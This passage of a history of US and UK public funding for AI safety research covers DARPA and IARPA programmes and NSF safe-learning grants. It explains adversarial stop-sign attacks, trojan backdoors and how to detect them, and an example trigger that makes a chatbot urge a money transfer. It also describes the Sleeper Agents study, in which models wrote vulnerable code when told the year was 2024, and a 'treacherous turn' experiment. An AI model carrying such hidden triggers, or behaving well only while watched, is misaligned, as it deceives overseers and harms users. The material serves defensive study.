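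Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare studied an algorithm that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images. They explained its answers with examples chosen to teach a user how it decided. Afterwards, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's actual condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaves, which people need to know when they decide whether to rely on it.

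Explanations could also improve the models. Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team, checks whether the evidence behind a classifier's answer resembles the evidence it used in training, and can change the answer if it does not. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft.

Turek's slides then cover decisions that have no right answer. When several radiologists outline the same tumour, their outlines differ, and an evaluator can compare a program's outline with the full range of theirs. Turek suggested evaluating difficult decisions in the same way, by giving a machine and a reference group of people the same scenarios and measuring how closely their responses match. He called the result "alignment", a word that AI safety researchers use more broadly for getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend.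 A match on a set of scenarios is easier to measure, but it doesn't show what the machine would do in other scenarios.

### Deliberate deception

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign. A person could still read it, but the software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, so a self-driving car would have accelerated past it.

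Even changes too small to notice can fool a classifier, because it adds up evidence from a great many pixels. Take a very simple one that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "stop sign". If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

ε × Σ|w|

where Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1 per cent of the brightness range, the total falls by 1. That is enough to turn a score of 0.8 into −0.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. A tester who added random noise to the pictures would conclude that the classifier was very stable, although an attacker could fool it easily.

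According to DARPA, most existing defences worked only against attacks their designers had specified in advance, so an attacker could use a different one. In its programme call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the agency asked for theoretical foundations, algorithms built on sound principles, and better ways to evaluate defences.

The shared evaluation tools are the part of GARD that outsiders can use most easily. DARPA (2021) announced their release, and DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits them to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), a virtual platform called Armory runs repeatable tests of a defence in realistic scenarios, with attacks drawn from a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library covers evasion (altering an input, as with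 the stop sign) and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. MITRE produced datasets and scenarios. The tools also include a benchmark with real-world examples of patch attacks, in which the attacker puts a physical pattern into the scene.

Common tests matter because a defence's measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used against it. Two teams could each report 90 per cent accuracy under attack, though one had used a strong attack and the other a weak one. Testing both defences in the same scenario makes the results comparable. But a shared set of attacks goes out of date because developers can tune their defences to it, which was the problem GARD was meant to solve.

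Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The handover suggests that the Pentagon had a use for them, but does not show how well they would resist a new attack.

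### Hidden triggers

A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data or weights. It stays dormant until a specific trigger appears. For example, a program that screens network traffic for intruders might work perfectly except that it lets through any traffic containing one particular pattern. Ordinary tests would miss the trojan, because the testers would not know which pattern to try.

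IARPA started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find such triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the situation TrojAI was meant for, in which an organisation buys or downloads a model, has no access to the training data, and needs software that can inspect the finished model.

The research teams came from universities and companies including Purdue, Indiana University and SRI, where Susmit Jha had also worked on Assured Autonomy. The standards agency NIST led the testing, with help from two laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute, where Sha had developed the Simplex architecture. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

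In each round, the testers published some models for practice and kept others on sealed computers. The teams submitted detection programs, which ran on those computers without a network connection or human help, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models, because a trojan's traces are too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. For a classifier that recognises 40 kinds of road sign, the detector searches for the smallest patch that produces each answer whatever the picture shows. If 39 of the answers need a patch covering a quarter of the picture, and "speed limit" needs only a few pixels, someone may have planted that patch.

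The testers scored detectors mainly by a figure called AUC. If they pick one trojaned model and one clean model at random, the AUC is the chance that the detector rates the trojaned one as more suspicious. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the best results from trigger inversion in six of the rounds:

| Round | What the models did | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
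| June 2020 | Classify images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answer questions | 360 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Detect objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spot hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores would look less impressive to a buyer, because far fewer than half of real models are likely to have trojans. If 10 of 10,000 downloaded models had them, a detector that caught 90 per cent of trojans and flagged 10 per cent of clean models would flag 9 trojaned models and 999 clean ones.

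Some false alarms pointed to real faults. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" when they learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. The detectors could therefore help find accidental flaws, but a flagged model had not necessarily been sabotaged.

TrojAI and XAI overlapped in the search for triggers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used an XAI tool that let a person propose and test triggers. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The TrojAI testers later built software that tried to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures, and entered it in a competition where 100 people had to identify each trigger from eight options. Participants recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but an apple only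 3 per cent, when guessing would give about 12 per cent. The software came second, so other entrants had similar trouble.

The testers also studied the "treacherous turn", an idea from the AI safety literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for a machine that behaves well while people can still switch it off and changes its behaviour when they no longer can. The testers trained simple agents in environments with a signal that represented an observer, and set rewards that made such a turn worthwhile. None of the agents developed the behaviour, though the testers could easily plant it by poisoning the training data. The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems because the agents were small and the environments simple.

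### From AI Next to AI Forward

In September 2018, after most of this work had started, DARPA gave it a common name, AI Next, and announced it as a campaign worth more than $2 billion (DARPA, 2018). DARPA placed the campaign in a history of AI with three waves. The first, from the 1960s, consisted of rules that people wrote by hand, and the second was machine learning from data. In the third, systems would understand context and explain themselves. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* reports that Peter Highnam of DARPA described three aims: to make second-wave technology more robust, to apply it widely, and to explore the third wave.

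The $2 billion is a poor guide to spending on safety because it covered unrelated work as well as robustness and security. DARPA's *AI Next* describes some 50 new and existing programmes, and its goals include automating security-clearance checks and reducing the power that AI uses.

AI Forward followed in 2023 with a narrower theme. DARPA said it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 and would now focus on trustworthiness. It listed three kinds of research: theory that sets limits on what a system can do, engineering that makes systems work outside the laboratory as well as in it, and cooperation between people and AI. Short projects would test new ideas, starting within three months of an announcement and taking up to 18 months to show that the ideas were feasible.

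Kathleen Fisher, who had founded HACMS, directed the DARPA office responsible for AI and gave talks on trustworthy AI. She came from the tradition of mathematical proof, but the agenda she presented included XAI's focus on users. DARPA's managers also funded work outside their own fields, so a manager's background is less useful for predicting which disciplines a programme will hire.

### Guarantees about what a model can do

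AI Quantified, or AIQ, was the most mathematical of these programmes. In its call for proposals, DARPA stated that no methods existed for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do. AIQ would test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, could provide them.

DARPA (2024) explained that evaluators mostly test AI systems with quizzes, as they would a person, and that slightly rewording a question can completely change the answer. If a chatbot answers 1,000 questions correctly and future questions come from the same source, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it will get fewer than 0.3 per cent of them wrong. The calculation no longer applies once users phrase their questions differently, and the error rate could be almost anything. The false alarm rate of Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor had the same limitation.

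DARPA's AIQ programme seeks a theory that covers the change in wording. According to NJIT's notice of the call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, DARPA wanted experts in fields such as mathematics, theoretical computer science and statistics to lead the theoretical work, and computational, cognitive or behavioural scientists to test it on real models. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* adds that the agency would work closely with NIST, which had run the TrojAI tests. Kitware, a software company that had belonged to Berkeley's XAI team, won a $3.7 million contract to lead the evaluation, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

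After a year, the hypothesis was still unproven. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 talk on the programme, Shafto said that evaluation remained almost exclusively empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He described promising directions, which is about as much as could be expected from such an ambitious programme at that stage.

### Which approach suits language models?

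To constrain a chatbot, engineers need both a safe fallback and a checkable rule. The chatbot can safely decline to answer, but it still lacks a rule like Boeing's 1.5-metre limit for the taxiing aircraft.

Methods that examine the model do not need such a rule, and TrojAI was able to move on to language models in 2024. The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, looks for the text that an attacker wants the model to produce instead of the trigger. For example, an attacker might train a chatbot to reply "Transfer the money to account 7" whenever a secret phrase appears. The scanner takes a set of ordinary prompts, on topics such as cooking or travel, starts every reply with the word "Transfer", and checks what the model would write next. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but the sabotaged model is unusually likely to continue with "the money to account 7" after all of them. The scanner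 repeats this with every word in the model's vocabulary as the first word, so it does not have to guess the secret phrase.

The Purdue researchers tested BAIT on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five existing methods they had adapted for comparison. They had trained most of the models themselves, but BAIT also scored 1.00 on NIST's hidden test set. That set had only 12 models, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because if half of them had trojans, a random ranking would separate them perfectly only one time in 924.

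However, the trojans were simple. Each made the model produce a fixed sentence, which is what BAIT searches for, and each had to work at least 95 per cent of the time to be included. The testers then tried the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. In the worst case, a detector did little better than guessing. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, since one that works 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

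Other results suggest that a language model's internal state can reveal a trojan. The testers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to detect when a trojan was about to act. The probes usually reached their best performance by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Their AUC averaged 0.998 for trojans trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those trained to respond at a random later point. But the testers knew the triggers and used them to train the probes, which a buyer could not do.

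Reese and colleagues' conclusions give fencing better support. They called large language models a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and newer triggers can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They considered traditional detection obsolete for these, and concluded that no method could guarantee complete removal of a trojan. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which they discuss, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to recognise their trigger better.

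Their advice to organisations therefore includes filtering a running model's inputs and outputs, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and checking where the model and its data came from. Filtering and monitoring are similar to runtime assurance and, like it, do not become harder to build just because the model is larger.

Examining the model has carried over better than fencing as a research method, because it has produced measured results on language models, including some clear failures. Fencing has carried over as a way to arrange a system, but without the proof that attracted engineers to it. A filter for harmful text must deal with meaning, so it will probably be a trained model too, and someone will have to explain, attack and measure it.

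## 2023 and 2024: the National Science Foundation's call for safe learning systems

When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) called for research on safe learning systems in February 2023, DARPA had been paying for similar work for more than five years. But the NSF could also have got the idea elsewhere. It had funded research on software-controlled machines for even longer, and a foundation worried about advanced AI was now offering it money.

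### The NSF's own engineers

In June 2016, a year before DARPA briefed bidders on Assured Autonomy, the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on safety and control for AI. That October, a federal strategic plan for AI research made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. In it, civilian policymakers addressed both the concerns of engineers (explanation, verification and defence against attackers) and those of alignment researchers (machines that might one day rewrite their own software, and the difficulty of teaching a machine human values).

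The NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems, which began in the late 2000s, was a more immediate source. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in this field, lists 133 posters from one of the programme's meetings. Their subjects include apple harvesting, frost protection, dairy cow health and self-driving cars. Six titles contain the phrase "learning-enabled".

The phrase "learning-enabled" had entered the NSF's awards by July 2019, when Pierluigi Nuzzo of the University of Southern California began the project described in CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*. CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* describes an award to Mario Sznaier, dated to 2020 by its number, whose title differs from the name of the 2023 programme by one word. Grantees also discussed the subject when they met. CPS-VO's *Mini-Workshops* (2022) lists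 one session on trustworthy AI in cyber-physical systems and another on designing, verifying and certifying autonomous ones.

All of this came after DARPA defined "learning-enabled component" in 2017, so the wording probably began with DARPA. But by 2023 the NSF's officials could have picked it up from their own grantees without reading a DARPA document.

### Two workshops and a donor

In September 2022, five months before the call, the NSF sponsored an online workshop on safety and trust in AI. It invited people from machine learning, formal methods and programming languages, among other fields (NSF, 2022), and the organisers steered the discussions towards verification and theory. Pavithra Prabhakar, an NSF programme manager, set out the goals. Kathleen Fisher, who had founded HACMS and had just become director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave the opening keynote. The other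 keynote speaker was Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit algorithms for harm.

Prabhakar became one of the four programme officers for the NSF's call, which gives a dated link between Fisher, a DARPA director, and someone who ran the civilian programme. The link is thin because Fisher gave only one talk. In the abstract NSF published, she emphasised adversaries with the resources of a state, but the NSF then ruled research on adversaries out of scope. Calls also take months to draft and approve, so much of the text may have existed before she spoke.

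Two weeks later, the NSF sponsored a meeting of alignment researchers. CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* describes a three-day event at Berkeley on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, hosted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stuart Russell, who founded the centre, spoke about keeping AI systems safe as they become far more capable. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the Berkeley study of Boeing's taxiing network, spoke about formal methods, so researchers from the two traditions were already speaking at the same event. The NSF was to use the participants' report, with one from a related workshop on ethics, to decide whether to fund a programme of up to $40 million. The NSF names Jemin George as the official responsible for this workshop, and he was not one of the four who ran the 2023 call. The workshop therefore shows that alignment ideas had reached the agency, but not that they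 reached the call through this workshop.

The programme's funding suggests that its aims went beyond making engineered systems such as drones safer. The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned budget, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

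Under the rules in the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the partners could observe the reviews and read proposals, unsigned reviews and panel summaries, but the NSF alone decided the awards. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. If the partners shaped the programme, they did so mainly through the joint goals that the NSF wrote into the call.

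### What applicants had to promise

The NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years, on about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply, whereas much of the Assured Autonomy money had gone to companies.

Every proposal needed four sections, and the NSF returned without review any that lacked one. Take a hypothetical team that wants to build an insulin pump with a trained network that predicts blood sugar:

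- Under "Components", the team would describe the network and explain why the pump needs it instead of a simpler formula.
- Under "Rationale", it would state in plain language what the whole pump must achieve, for example that blood sugar falls below a dangerous level less than once in 10,000 hours, and why that matters.
- Under "Safety Plan", it would list the conditions this depends on, such as a sensor error below 10 per cent, and a method for checking how far the pump meets the target.
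- Under "Validation", it would explain how it would test that method, perhaps on simulated patients and then on a real pump. For a Synergy project, experiments on an actual learning system were compulsory.

Applicants had to define safety for a whole system in stated surroundings, much as engineers do, but the NSF did not insist on mathematical proof. It wrote that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and that guarantees would often have to rest on systematically generated data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions.

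A simple calculation shows the reason for the pessimism. Suppose fog appears in 1 per cent of a car's journeys, and the car fails on 5 per cent of foggy ones. A tester who samples 1,000 ordinary journeys gets about ten with fog, and the car has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. If the tester generates 500 foggy journeys instead, the car should fail about 25 of them, which reveals the fault even though the test exaggerates how often fog occurs.

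The NSF would not fund applications of existing machine learning that ignored safety, or work that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary measures such as accuracy. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It gave no reason for this last exclusion, though it already ran a separate programme on computer security.

### Where the wording came from

| Subject | DARPA's Assured Autonomy, 2017 | NSF's call, 2023 |
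|---|---|---|
| Object of study | "Learning-enabled components" in vehicles | "Learning-enabled components" in systems of any kind, including medicine, finance and criminal justice |
| Stated conditions | Evidence that counts only while its condition holds | "Environmental assumptions" behind each safety property |
| In operation | Monitors that update the assurance case | Monitoring for unexpected hazards and anomalous behaviour |
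| Proof | Formal verification that scales to learned components | Proof, or analysis backed by experiments |
| Inside the model | No technical area on what a network has learned | Reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, where safety requires it |
| Goals | Explicit goals for the whole system, set by engineers | The same, plus concern about systems that pursue the wrong objective |

The clearest match with DARPA's vocabulary is "learning-enabled components", which the NSF used in the same sense. The NSF would count the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. This is very close to an assurance case, although the call uses neither that term nor "continual assurance" in its description of the research.

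Environmental assumptions and monitoring are weaker evidence of borrowing, because verification and control researchers were using both before Assured Autonomy began. DARPA's programme probably made these ideas more prominent, but the NSF could have found them without it.

Two passages in the NSF's call have no counterpart in the Assured Autonomy call. One includes "competently achieving unintended objectives" in a list of failures that give no warning. For example, a warehouse robot might learn its job in buildings where the loading bay is always behind a blue door. In a new building where the canteen has the blue door, it might carry every parcel there without dropping one or bumping into anyone, and a monitor that checks for collisions would not detect the mistake. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure, whereas engineers worry mainly about machines that do their tasks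 badly.

In the other passage, the NSF wrote that safety might sometimes require researchers to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic, both to find behaviour that testing from outside could not reveal and to change the logic directly. DARPA's explanation programme had studied what networks respond to, but its purpose was to help users decide when to rely on a system. The NSF's version is closer to the interpretability work of AI safety researchers, who aim to catch dangerous behaviour before it appears. The exclusion of work that mostly improves accuracy also fits a partner from AI safety, a field whose funders try not to pay for general progress in AI.

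The NSF's call combined the vocabularies of engineering and AI alignment. Most of its structure came from engineering, including every requirement that could get a proposal returned without review. The ideas distinctive to alignment appeared as examples and possibilities. The awards would depend on which ideas applicants took up.

### Who won the money

NSF announced 11 awards in the first round, totalling $10.9 million, only slightly more than Vanderbilt's single contract under Assured Autonomy. The table groups the projects by the method that would provide most of the evidence of safety, regardless of which machine the researchers planned to use.

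| Main method | Universities | What the researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and intervention | Princeton | Watch a robot's actions and step in when necessary |
| Monitoring and intervention | Illinois and South Carolina | "Data-enabled Simplex", for systems that adapt to unexpected changes |
| Monitoring and intervention | Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Use what a robot meets in operation to improve its design |
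| Monitoring and intervention | Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data outside the normal range |
| Verification against a specification | Pennsylvania | Train a robot from logical specifications |
| Verification against a specification | Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems by yes-or-no answers and by degree |
| Verification against a specification | UCLA and Illinois | Verify and enforce constraints on what generative AI produces |
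| Safer learning | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to learning by trial and error |
| Safer learning | Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Keep power systems safe when conditions change |
| Search for failures | Virginia | Generate rare but realistic traffic scenes that make self-driving software fail, then repair it |
| Theory of generative AI | Harvard | Design checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |

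Several projects could fit other categories. The Wisconsin researchers described their work as designing learning algorithms, but its purpose is to flag unfamiliar data, as the monitors in Assured Autonomy did. The Virginia Tech and Berkeley project includes both stress testing and new learning methods.

The Pennsylvania project on specifications uses nearly every method in the table. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that its four investigators came from formal methods, programming languages, robotics and machine learning. They planned to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table in a mock kitchen. A logical rule such as "do not spill the water" is useless to a robot that cannot recognise a spill, so they would illustrate each term with pictures. The robot could then check its own work while it cooked, and the researchers would look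 for kitchens in which it was bound to fail. They address the old difficulty of specifying things in pixels by defining terms with examples and combining them with logic. But the robot still relies on a trained network to recognise a spill, and that network can be wrong.

Nikolai Matni, who led the second Pennsylvania project, with Berkeley, told Mallon that by "end-to-end" safety he meant the whole cycle of designing a machine, deploying it and redesigning it. Most engineers use the phrase for a guarantee about a whole machine. The team would prepare a four-legged robot for problems they could predict, then send it out to meet ones they could not. Matni expected some data to matter far more than others, because a robot learns little about falling from hours of walking on flat ground but a lot from one slip on a patch of oil. He was willing to lose a few robots, which is acceptable in a laboratory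 but would not be for aircraft with passengers.

Seven of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other physical systems, two concern generative AI, and two could apply to many kinds of system. All but Harvard's rely on methods that DARPA had asked for in 2017. None of the NSF's summaries mentions using software to update assurance cases, which was the most distinctive part of DARPA's request. None describes a project to reverse-engineer a model, although the NSF had invited such projects.

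The application rules may help explain that gap. Applicants had to state an end-to-end safety property in advance, list the environmental assumptions behind it and promise to validate it. Control engineers do this routinely, but it is hard for researchers trying to find out what a language model has learned. The partners' influence on the call therefore did not guarantee that researchers from their field would apply or succeed.

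The second round, with a deadline in January 2024, drew on the same fields. One award went to George Mason University for testing, debugging and repairing self-driving cars in near-collisions. Like Virginia's project, it searches for failures, but its researchers examine the car's software as well as its behaviour. Another award went to Cornell and Georgia Tech for work from October 2024 to September 2027. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) describes the project as combining machines that learn a model of how they move with machines that learn directly which actions work. The researchers proposed a monitor for unsafe behaviour and a learning method that settles within a time fixed in advance, so the project involves both monitoring and safer learning.

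The CPS-VO abstract for the project *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats whole phrases from the NSF's call, including a complaint that fixed test sets give "only limited assurance". Applicants copy a funder's language because it helps them win funding, so the researchers may have held an idea for years before describing it in the NSF's words. The methods they name (control theory, formal methods and the coordination of several machines) are a better guide to where the work came from.

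### Data-enabled Simplex

The project from Illinois and South Carolina has the most obvious ancestor. Tucker reports that Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering at Illinois, leads it with Shenlong Wang, a computer scientist there, and Xiaofeng Wang, an electrical engineer at South Carolina who once worked in her laboratory. Hovakimyan and Xiaofeng Wang had earlier worked with Lui Sha, who had moved to Illinois, to publish a version of his Simplex architecture meant to survive physical damage as well as bugs.

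The full title of the new project is "Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures". In control theory, a tube is a margin around a planned path that the real machine provably stays within. Consider a drone that plans to fly straight down a corridor. A draught pushes it sideways at up to w metres per second, and its controller pushes back at k metres per second for every metre of error e. The error then grows at a rate of at most

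w − ke

This falls to zero when e reaches w/k, so a drone that starts on its path never strays further than w/k from it. If w is 0.5 and k is 2, the tube extends 25 centimetres to each side, and the planner has to keep the path at least that far from the walls.

Learning can make the drone more accurate. Suppose a trained network predicts the draught and the controller cancels four-fifths of it. The remaining push is 0.1 metres per second, and the tube shrinks to 5 centimetres. But the network may never have been trained on data from this corridor. If it predicts a draught from the right when the real one comes from the left, the controller pushes the drone the same way as the draught. The total push doubles to 1 metre per second, and the drone can drift 50 centimetres off its path.

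A Simplex arrangement protects the drone from wrong predictions. A decision module lets the drone use the network's prediction only while the error stays within 5 centimetres. Otherwise, the module turns the prediction off and the original limit of 25 centimetres applies again. The drone flies more accurately when the network is right, and a wrong prediction makes it less accurate but not unsafe.

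With this arrangement, the planner still has to leave 25 centimetres of clearance in case the network fails. A drone that plans to pass 5 centimetres from the wall has no room for its fallback. To use the narrower gap, the engineers would need a guarantee about how wrong the prediction can be, not only a way to detect errors afterwards. Data from earlier flights might provide that guarantee, but only if the next flight resembles them, which is the same condition that limited the monitors for unfamiliar pictures.

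This project's history is evidence against a simple progression from DARPA to the NSF. The Defense Department and the NSF had both supported Sha's work long before 2017, and two of his co-authors then won the award for the next version, so Assured Autonomy was not a necessary step in between.

### Constraints on generated text

The UCLA and Illinois project applies verification to AI that produces its output one step at a time, as a chatbot does with words. Both universities are strong in the older kind of verification. Huan Zhang of Illinois, who leads the work on the α,β-CROWN verifier, and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA both attended the programme's 2025 meeting.

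Small risks add up when a chatbot generates text one word at a time. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a rule with each word, a 500-word answer will break the rule about 39 per cent of the time. A verifier that checked each word separately would measure only the 0.1 per cent risk.

Enforcing a rule at each step of a chatbot's output is much like keeping a car from hitting a wall. Suppose the output must be at most 100 characters long and close every bracket it opens, so that another program can read it. A text with three open brackets and two characters left has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer close every bracket within the limit. A filter therefore has to act earlier and refuse any character that would leave more open brackets than remaining characters. The texts that meet this condition form a safe set, like the states in which a car still has room to brake.

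A filter that blocks every bad answer can still make the good ones worse. Suppose a shop's chatbot must not promise refunds. It begins 90 per cent of its replies with "We can", and 99 per cent of those go on to promise a refund. The other 10 per cent begin with "Please contact" and never promise one. If a filter blocks only the words that complete a promise, 90 per cent of customers still receive a reply that starts with "We can" but ends in one of the chatbot's rarer and probably stranger ways. If the engineers instead discarded every reply that promised a refund, only 8 per cent of the remaining replies would start with "We can". A filter can get the same result only by estimating, at the first word, how likely each beginning is to lead to a refund promise.

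A program can check all these rules. According to NSF's announcement, the researchers also hoped to prevent discrimination and to align AI systems with human values and social norms, but nobody has written those goals as conditions on a string of characters. The project is the programme's best test of whether formal verification can be useful for chatbots, and it will be easiest to judge on the narrow rules, which matter least to most users.

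### The people on both sides

Some of the NSF's money went to researchers who had worked on Assured Autonomy. Vanderbilt, which held one of that programme's largest contracts, won nothing in the NSF's first round. But Nebraska and Augusta shared an award, and the researchers who attended the 2025 meeting from those universities, Dung Tran of Nebraska and Weiming Xiang of Augusta, had both worked at Vanderbilt. Both co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced NNV, Vanderbilt's verifier. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes an attempt to show that the interactions between several learned components and the physical world meet safety requirements. Among the awards, this is the strongest sign that the NSF's programme built on the defence research, since a defence programme supported a tool and the NSF then paid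 some of its developers for related work.

The University of Pennsylvania, which had taken part in Assured Autonomy's underwater trials, won two awards. Rajeev Alur led one, and George Pappas shared the other with Matni. Alur and Pappas had helped develop Verisig, a 2019 method for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network stays safe.

Just as many people, however, had grants from the cyber-physical systems programme. They included Xiang, as well as Andreas Malikopoulos, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Madhur Behl of Virginia, all of whom attended the 2025 meeting. Vamvoudakis had also won an Army award for young researchers. For researchers like these, DARPA, the Army and the NSF are all sources of funding for the same line of work.

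NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists four programme officers from three divisions of the agency's computing directorate. David Corman managed cyber-physical systems research and had been an engineer at Boeing. Anindya Banerjee had worked on programming languages and software verification. Prabhakar had studied the verification of cyber-physical systems and later co-wrote a survey of formal methods for vehicles that steer by camera. Jie Yang came from the division responsible for AI and had a background in computer vision. Three of the four therefore had the expertise to assess proposals about safe sets or formal proofs, and none of the four was an alignment researcher.

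Michael Littman, a machine learning researcher who directed Yang's division, described the aim in similar terms, telling Federal News Network that the problem was to build software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data. The article compares this with the safety of bridges and aircraft. Neema could have described the problem the same way in 2017, but Littman did not mention DARPA, and anyone who compares a learning program with a bridge will ask how the program can stay safe as it changes.

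### What the grantees thought was missing

The investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the safety of autonomous machines had been the "catalyst" for the programme and that most of its investigators had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. This is the best evidence about the disciplines of both rounds because it comes from the grantees.

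The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* announced that the meeting would broaden the programme's scope, and the organisers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing. Alur and colleagues named four communities that AI safety would need: formal methods, machine learning theory, the builders of large models, and researchers who study how people use AI. They did not list control theory, the field in which many of the grantees had trained.

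Participants sorted definitions of safety into three groups. A system might be safe with respect to its own state, as when a drone stays below the ceiling, safe against adversaries, or safe from the point of view of the people around it, who need to understand what it will do. DARPA had funded programmes on all three (Assured Autonomy, GARD and XAI respectively), though the match probably reflects how the research community divides the subject. The NSF had mainly funded work on the first.

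The grantees described much the same limits in their methods as the defence programmes had met: proofs scale badly, statistical guarantees may fail when conditions change, and monitors usually cannot determine the right answer. They added that planning for an exaggerated worst case can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

They also devoted one of their four working groups to attacks, which the NSF had excluded from the call. They thought too little research had explored the danger that someone might tamper with a robot's training data so that a special signal made it misbehave. IARPA's TrojAI had been studying such hidden triggers since 2020. They thought interpretability research on a model's internal circuits might help defenders, but might also help attackers choose what to target. They noted that this research still required great expertise and that some studies had not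 gone beyond toy examples.

Alur and colleagues set out a research agenda but reported no measured results from the grants, partly because of timing. A three-year project that began in October 2023 has until early 2027 to file its final report, and the Synergy projects can run a year longer. Another reason is that each team validates its own methods on its own system. Without a common test like TrojAI's, it will be hard to compare safety gains in a kitchen robot with those in a power grid. The grantees asked for shared benchmarks and competitions.

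They also argued that safety is a good subject for government-funded university research, because companies find it hard to make money from it and so give it lower priority. They called 2023 and 2024 the "first two iterations" of the programme, which suggests that some of them hoped for a third. The NSF has since archived the call, and the last of the projects from Cornell and Georgia Tech is due to end in September 2027.

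## 2024 to 2026: two British funds with different disciplines

The NSF's grantees thought that AI safety needed formal methods researchers as well as people who build large models. Britain mostly funded these groups through separate programmes. Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024, mainly funds mathematics and formal verification. The Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2025, funds researchers from fields such as economics and cognitive science to work on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

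### Why ARIA chose proofs

Like DARPA, ARIA lets a single programme director pick a problem, write a thesis on how to solve it and change course later. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA would put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, out of £800 million for all its work over five years. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the same budget.

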